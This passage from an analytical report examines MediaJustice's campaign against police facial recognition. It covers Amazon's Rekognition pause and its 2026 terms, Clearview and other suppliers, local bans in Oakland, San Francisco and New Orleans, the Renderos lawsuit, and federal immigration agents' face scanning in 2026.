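MediaJustice has a stronger claim to credit for the 2021 extension, because it led that campaign, but the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. The pause was due to end on 10 June and Congress had not passed the rules Amazon said it was waiting for, so Amazon would have had to make a decision within weeks even without a campaign. Resuming police sales little more than a year after George Floyd's death would have been awkward, and MediaJustice made it more so. Without evidence from inside Amazon, nobody can say how much that added pressure affected the decision.

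It is also unclear how many searches the pause prevented. As of January 2019, Amazon had refused to give Congress basic information about its government customers.

### What Amazon's policy covers in 2026

The pause is still in force, but it covers only police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, according to the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, as updated in May 2026.

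| Use of Rekognition | Position under the 2026 terms |
|---|---|
| A police department compares faces in a criminal investigation | Suspended |
| A police department compares faces to find a missing person | Allowed |
| Another law enforcement agency compares faces in a criminal investigation | Apparently allowed, under conditions |
| Police use features that do not compare faces | Outside the moratorium |

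The third row is an inference from the wording of the terms. They set conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations, defined as a government body whose main work is investigating, arresting and prosecuting. If the moratorium covered every such body, the conditions would apply to almost no one. Under these conditions, a trained person must independently examine the evidence before anyone acts on an identification that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must also publish a description of how it uses facial recognition and, except in an emergency, get a court order or another independent review before using the software for sustained surveillance of a particular person.

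Accounts conflict on whether the pause ever covered federal agencies. In May 2021 MediaJustice described it as a ban on sales to "federal and local law enforcement". Devich-Cyril had written the year before that Amazon had made no promise about federal agencies, and Amazon's later statements support Devich-Cyril's account. In Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, a spokesperson said the pause had applied to police departments' criminal investigations since June 2020. Amazon's original announcement did not mention that limit, and archived copies of the service terms show it only from 26 June, 16 days later. MediaJustice therefore had some reason to read the promise broadly.

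In January 2024, the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in a Justice Department list of AI projects. The FBI was using it in Project Tyr to search lawfully acquired images and videos for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". The list did not mention facial recognition, and Rekognition can find a gun in a picture without comparing faces. The FBI declined to tell Computer Weekly whether it had access to the facial recognition features. The public record does not show whether the FBI has used Rekognition to identify people.

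The FBI may also have an indirect route to Rekognition. The Government Accountability Office's 2023 audit *Facial Recognition Technology* examined how seven federal agencies used outside face search services between October 2019 and March 2022. According to Criminal Legal News, the services the FBI used included tools from Thorn and Marinus Analytics, two of the organisations Amazon had exempted. If those tools ran on Rekognition, the FBI could benefit from it in trafficking cases without being Amazon's customer.

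A former employee, Charles Forrest, has accused Amazon of breaking the pause in Britain by supplying Rekognition for the national police database. Amazon denied this, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Biometric Update had not verified Forrest's documents.

Amazon can change these terms whenever it likes. In its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders, it still argued against banning facial recognition merely because people might misuse it, and said that the pause would give governments time to make rules. Congress was still debating rules in September 2026, when Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, reported on a renewed bill to require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems. The bill would cover the federal agencies that Amazon's pause leaves out.

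### Other suppliers, and Ring

After 2020, police could still get face searches from other companies. NEC defended the technology after the three companies' announcements, and Clearview AI had 2,400 active law enforcement accounts, some of them free trials, according to Biometric Update. The NYPD (2026), which has used facial recognition since 2011, names DataWorks Plus and Idemia as its suppliers.

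Clearview, whose database consists of pictures copied from the internet, sells to both small and large agencies. MediaJustice has separately fought the company in court. Atlas of Surveillance's *Galveston Police Department* records that the Texas department was using Clearview's software in June 2026. Atlas of Surveillance's *Oklahoma City Police Department* lists $37,000 of approved spending on Clearview through July. At the federal level, ID Tech Wire (2026) reports a new agreement with Customs and Border Protection and an existing $9.2 million ICE contract.

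The strategy's main weakness is that it puts little pressure on these suppliers. Few people buy anything from Idemia or DataWorks Plus, so a boycott would do them little harm, and their staff chose to work for companies that sell identification. Switching suppliers also affects Devich-Cyril's two arguments differently. Idemia supplied one of the search algorithms in which NIST found no detectable racial gap in false matches, so a department that chose that algorithm over Rekognition might make fewer mistakes about Black people, but it would be just as able to identify protesters.

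Amazon also remains involved in policing through Ring, its doorbell camera business. In 2019 it said it had partnerships with more than 200 law enforcement agencies, and Devich-Cyril complained that it expanded them during the 2020 protests. Los Angeles police used Ring video to investigate people at those protests, according to MediaJustice's 2021 letter. Police can run a still from a doorbell video through another company's facial recognition software, so Ring can help them search for faces without doing so itself.

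Public pressure has also changed Amazon's plans for Ring. In February 2026 Ring cancelled a planned link with Flock, which sells licence plate cameras to police, after a Super Bowl advertisement for a feature that finds lost pets alarmed viewers. A Ring spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the link had never been live and that no videos had passed between the services. Android Authority reported that Ring kept Community Requests, its existing programme with local police. Ring also kept Familiar Faces, an optional feature that recognises people at the door, which Senator Markey's office has urged Amazon to remove.

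## Support for local bans and moratoria

If Amazon stops selling facial recognition software to police, they can buy it from another company, but a law can forbid them from using it, whoever the supplier is. In May 2018, however, the cities around Devich-Cyril's home in Oakland were mostly passing milder laws called oversight ordinances. These require police to disclose their surveillance tools and adopt rules for using them, but don't necessarily ban any of the tools.

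### Oversight ordinances and the objection to them

In ACLU of Northern California's *Support for the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance* (2019), 25 organisations explained to San Francisco's supervisors how such a law works. A department that wants a new surveillance tool must tell the public how the tool works and draft rules for its use. Elected officials then consider the proposal at a public meeting, and if they approve it, the department reports on the tool every year. Santa Clara County, Oakland, Berkeley and several other California governments already had similar laws, and the signatories credited them with better decisions, such as safeguards on body cameras in Santa Clara County.

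Democracy Now! asked Devich-Cyril about the Berkeley and Oakland laws in the interview about Amazon. They liked the disclosure under these laws but worried that a use policy gives a brutal police department "a license, a way, to obtain this technology", when the aim was to keep the technology away from it. The Center for Media Justice still supported people organising for these ordinances, because it thought some policy was better than none. Devich-Cyril said that local laws and the fight for "complete abolition" were both necessary.

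They also acknowledged the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group that rejected the ordinances outright. In *An Appeal to Advocates* (2016), published a month after Santa Clara County passed its law, the coalition argued that an ordinance legitimises the tools it regulates. It warned that an ordinance may also bring police more tools and money, and that the arrangement becomes harder to abolish once officers work under it routinely. The coalition demanded an end to all police surveillance technology. According to its later account, it and other community groups forced the ACLU and its partners to withdraw an ordinance for Los Angeles in 2017.

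Oakland's surveillance oversight law gave the police an argument against banning facial recognition, but it probably also helped opponents of the technology win the ban, because they had a commission to persuade and a law to amend. Media Alliance's *Oakland Becomes Third U.S. City to Ban Facial Recognition* (2019) reports that when the city considered the ban that year, its police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, replied that the existing surveillance rules were adequate for reviewing any future request. The coalition had feared that an oversight law would be used this way, but the council passed the ban anyway. A year later, the city's Privacy Advisory Commission unanimously proposed using the same ordinance to ban predictive policing as well.

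Disclosure also depends on whether police cooperate. New York's 2020 oversight law required the NYPD to publish policies for its surveillance tools. In *Defund the Police Algorithms*, published in The Nation around 2022, a watchdog group complains that the department still refused to name vendors and hid which agencies could see its data.

### What Oakland's ban forbids

Oakland's council gave final approval to its ban on 17 September 2019, without a dissenting vote. The ban forbids city agencies, including the police, from "acquiring, obtaining, retaining, requesting, or accessing" facial recognition, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), a group that campaigns against federal power. The definition covers any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify someone from their face. This would include an error-free product, so the ban is consistent with Devich-Cyril's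 argument that accuracy is not the main problem.

The ban also covers information that agencies outside the city have obtained with the software. Kirkpatrick had recommended that Oakland police use results from a system at the San Mateo sheriff's office, shared through a regional intelligence centre. A ban only on buying software would still have allowed this. The table applies the reported wording to some likely situations.

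| Situation | Under Oakland's wording |
|---|---|
| City police buy face search software | Forbidden |
| A city detective uses a free trial | Forbidden |
| City police ask another agency to run a search | Forbidden |
| A private group scans faces and alerts city police | The group may scan, but police probably may not use the alerts |
| A county or federal agency runs its own search in Oakland | Outside the ban |

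San Francisco's ordinance, also from 2019, banned city departments from using facial recognition and created an oversight procedure. The draft let the sheriff and the district attorney exempt themselves by declaring that they were acting in an investigative or prosecutorial role. The 25 organisations objected because this left the decision to the officials the law was supposed to restrain. In Santa Clara County, only the elected board or a court could decide that oversight would obstruct an investigation.

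### Bans, moratoria and company pauses

By the summer of 2020, Devich-Cyril was calling for an outright ban. In *Defund Facial Recognition*, they described government moratoria as less effective than a ban but "far more useful than short-term corporate moratoriums", and said a government moratorium could restrain police "on the road to" abolition.

They were referring to the moratorium in a bill that Senator Edward Markey and three other Democrats announced that June. According to MediaJustice's *Senators Markey and Merkley, and Reps. Jayapal, Pressley to Introduce Legislation* (2020), the bill would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress passed a law to allow it. State and local governments would have had to adopt their own moratoria to qualify for certain federal grants. The bill would also have let people sue over the misuse of their biometric data,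 allowed state attorneys general to take action, and barred courts from hearing evidence that an agency had gathered in violation of the law.

Congress did not pass the bill. Its sponsors tried again in March 2023 (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use of Facial*, 2023), and lawmakers were still debating a renewed version in September 2026.

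Devich-Cyril's ranking of government moratoria above company pauses is right about scope, because a moratorium binds police whichever company they buy from, but it's a poor guide to how long a restriction will last. California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras began in January 2020 and had a three-year limit. New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020 and dropped the ban in 2022. Amazon's pause has outlasted both, though Devich-Cyril trusted company pauses least.

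### What MediaJustice did for particular measures

MediaJustice's clearest role in a law that passed was in California. ACLU of Southern California's *The Body Camera Accountability Act (AB 1215)* lists the Center for Media Justice among the sponsors of the moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras, which more than 30 organisations supported. The governor signed it on 8 October 2019, while Devich-Cyril still led the group. In MediaJustice's *California Senate Passes AB 1215 Blocking Face Recognition on Police Body Cameras*, Myaisha Hayes said the group looked forward to organising for a permanent ban. No permanent ban followed, and ACLU of Northern California's *The Body Camera Accountability Act (AB 1215)* now describes the measure as having "temporarily stopped" police.

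In September 2019 the group also joined a campaign, started by the digital rights group Fight for the Future, for a federal ban on police use of facial recognition. The announcement, *Nearly 30 Organizations Plan Grassroots Push to Ban Law Enforcement Use* (2019), promised many emails and calls to lawmakers and warned that weak regulation could speed up adoption. Hayes's statement for the announcement made both of Devich-Cyril's arguments, about errors and discriminatory policing.

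After Devich-Cyril stepped down as director, MediaJustice endorsed Markey's bill in June 2020. That December it was one of 17 groups that signed EFF's *Community Support for the Privacy Advisory Commission’s Proposed Amendments* (2020), a letter asking Oakland to extend its ban to predictive policing, voice recognition and gait analysis, which identifies people by how they walk. The signatories pointed out that police had introduced licence plate readers to find stolen cars but now used them in all kinds of criminal investigations. They expected face searches to spread in the same way if the city allowed even a few uses. The council approved the extension unanimously, and it took effect in January 2021, according to CAIR, a Muslim civil rights group that had also signed.

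MediaJustice did not sign the 2019 letter supporting San Francisco's ordinance, though Media Alliance, a member of its network, did. It signed other letters, which shows public support but not that it changed anyone's vote. Local groups did much of the daily work of attending hearings and lobbying councils. In Vogel's *Battle Over Facial Recognition in New Orleans Will Shape Future of Surveillance*, the organiser Edith Romero recounts how a coalition called Eye on Surveillance campaigned for and won the city's 2020 ban.

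### Cutting the money

In *Defund Facial Recognition*, Devich-Cyril also proposed cutting the technology's funding and named several sources of money. City councils approve contracts with suppliers. The Department of Homeland Security had about $1.8 billion in preparedness grants for local communities that year, and some of those grants required recipients to spend at least a quarter on law enforcement. Police foundations, which are charities with corporate backers such as Amazon and Motorola, use private donations to buy surveillance equipment. Devich-Cyril also lists the Defense Department's 1033 Program, which gives police surplus military equipment, and the budgets of federal agencies such as Customs and Border Protection. Devich-Cyril doesn't say how much of the grant or foundation money went to facial recognition, so the contracts are the easiest target to identify.

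They cited Detroit, where protesters in about 40 cars had driven past council members' homes to oppose a contract extension with DataWorks Plus. Local organisers led the campaign. One of them, Tawana Petty, wanted the council to refuse the contract, end the city's camera programme and pass an oversight ordinance. Like Devich-Cyril, she considered abolition and oversight compatible demands.

Opponents lost on 29 September 2020, when the Detroit City Council voted 6–3 to pay $219,984 for two years of upgrades and maintenance for the city's facial recognition software, according to the Washington Examiner's *Detroit City Council greenlights $200,000 facial recognition contract*. Ikonomova (2020) reported in *Detroit facial recognition here to stay; City Council votes to extend contract* that about 30 people had spoken against the software at the hearing. By then the public knew that the software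 had led to the wrongful arrests of at least two Black men in the city.

A no vote from the council might not have stopped the searches. BridgeDetroit's *Detroit council approves facial recognition contract extension* reports that police went on using the software after the old contract ended in July. In Input's *Detroit votes to re-up funding for inaccurate surveillance software*, Clare Garvie of Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology says police hinted that they would keep using it without updates if the council voted no. Refusing to pay for maintenance may only leave a department with an older, less accurate version of software it already has, so the council would also have had to forbid the searches to end them.

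### Free trials and the lawsuit against Clearview AI

A ban can fail because police can run searches without buying anything. The Nation reported that activists in Alameda County, which includes Oakland, accused investigators of using a free trial of Clearview AI to get around a local ban. One practical advantage of a ban is that an auditor can look for a contract, but to find a trial account, the auditor has to search email or get the supplier's records.

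Steven Renderos, MediaJustice's executive director, is a plaintiff in a lawsuit against Clearview AI. He sued as an individual, not on behalf of MediaJustice, along with three other activists and two immigrant rights groups, Mijente and NorCal Resist. Renderos had found his face in Clearview's database, in pictures from political events that people had posted on social media. He told The Nation that such a database makes people less willing to take part in politics.

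Just Futures Law, which represents the plaintiffs, says on its page *Renderos et al v Clearview et al (Facial Recognition Surveillance)* that they filed the case in March 2021 against Clearview and four Californian law enforcement agencies they accuse of aiding the company. They want a court order rather than money. Their claims against Clearview include invasion of privacy under California's constitution and violation of the right of publicity (which protects people from the commercial use of their likeness without consent), neither of which depends on a wrong match.

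Clearview tried to end the case under a California law against baseless suits that punish people for speaking on public issues. It argued that supplying information to police was protected speech because it helped government deliberations. The trial judge, Evelio Grillo, rejected this in November 2022. He reasoned that the First Amendment does not cover taking someone's likeness for business purposes, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy complaint against Clearview proceeds after motions rejected*. In May 2025, an appeals court agreed that building a face database and selling it to police was not speech protected by the California law, Bloomberg Law reported.

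The claims against the police have gone less smoothly. In June 2022 the court upheld an objection from a police agency in El Segundo, and the plaintiffs had to amend their complaint.

No court has yet decided whether Clearview broke the law. The first jury trial involving the company is due to begin on 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. A victory for the plaintiffs could restrict Clearview's database well beyond a single city, which no local ban can do. It would probably not affect police departments that search their own mugshots with another company's software, because the claims concern pictures Clearview copied from the internet.

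### New Orleans and the retreat from bans

New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 after police admitted they had hidden their use of it from the council for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy group. Two years later, Mayor LaToya Cantrell asked the council to reverse the ban. EPIC and a coalition led by Fight for the Future objected that the technology had no demonstrated effect on crime, but the council replaced the ban with an ordinance that regulates police use, as Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) recounts. Police then violated the ordinance.

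Project NOLA, a private non-profit run by a former officer, then gave police a service that went beyond the new rules. It had more than 200 facial recognition cameras around the city. Its software compared passers-by with lists of wanted people and sent police live alerts, as Agaro (2025) describes in *Project Dystopia*. Police paused the alerts in April 2025, while The Washington Post was investigating them, and the newspaper published its findings in May. Police had broken the rules of the 2022 ordinance, though Democracy Now!'s *New Orleans Police Used Real-Time Facial Recognition Tracking Despite Ban* (2025) calls this a breach of a ban. The department said that using the network violated local law, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), a libertarian law firm.

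The council did not restore the ban in response, and two members proposed changing the law to let police use the network again for a long list of crimes. One of them, Oliver Thomas, withdrew the proposal that August, and a spokesperson for his mayoral campaign said it needed further study.

This history supports Devich-Cyril's distrust of regulation, since police ignored the rules and journalists, not auditors, exposed the violations. It is less clear that the original ban would have worked better, because the same department had already concealed its searches from the council. The ban would at least have made violations easier to prove, since officers could not have argued that an alert fell within a permitted use.

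Other governments have also loosened limits on police surveillance or considered doing so. Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition but loosened the rule in about 2022, for example to let them identify suspects from a police photograph database. In San Francisco, Mayor London Breed proposed weakening the city's oversight law. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU and Coalition Partners Join Forces* opposed her proposal as giving "unchecked power to the police".

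Officials who resist bans usually cite crime. Detroit police pointed to violence in the city when they defended their contract. Investigators reportedly used face searches to identify members of the crowd that attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and after the attack some people called for police to use the technology more widely. Freedom House's *Coalition Letter Requests Federal Moratorium on the Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) argued in response that the software was unnecessary, because investigators had made numerous arrests with evidence such as the attackers' own social media posts. Those arrests don't show that police could have found every attacker without face searches.

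### Federal agents and the law in 2026

A city's ban binds only the city's own agencies. In Minneapolis, which has banned its government from using facial recognition, federal immigration agents scanned people's faces on the street in early 2026. They used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a face and searches for it in several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes the app's use during Operation Metro Surge, which sent thousands of agents to Minnesota and, by the city's estimate, led to about 4,000 arrests.

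Agents do not know a stranger's immigration status, so they also collect information about citizens, including people at protests and people watching the agents work. Gurmu and colleagues, who criticize the operation, do not say how many scans or false matches there were. Devich-Cyril warned in 2020 that their face could be "identified, verified, and tracked" at a protest without their consent, and Gurmu and colleagues describe something close to this, which the city's ban could not prevent. The groups that wrote to President Biden in 2021 had called local and state governments "largely powerless" over how federal agencies use the technology, and had asked for an executive order and a federal law instead.

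Local bans spread quickly at first. Devich-Cyril counted at least nine cities with bans in mid-2020. The letter to Biden cited at least 15 municipalities in February 2021, and The Nation reported at least 17 cities about a year later. The last figure included New Orleans, so it was soon out of date. These totals also leave out states that restrict only some uses, and they don't distinguish strict bans like Oakland's from those with wide exceptions.

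In 2026 there is still no federal moratorium on facial recognition, and laws vary from place to place. Some campaigners have also sought to restrict its use by private companies. In November, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, endorsed a bill to ban it in places such as sports arenas and grocery shops, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *S.T.O.P., Ban the Scan Coalition Applaud Mamdani Endorsement*. The bill covers businesses open to the public, so it would not stop the NYPD from running its own searches.
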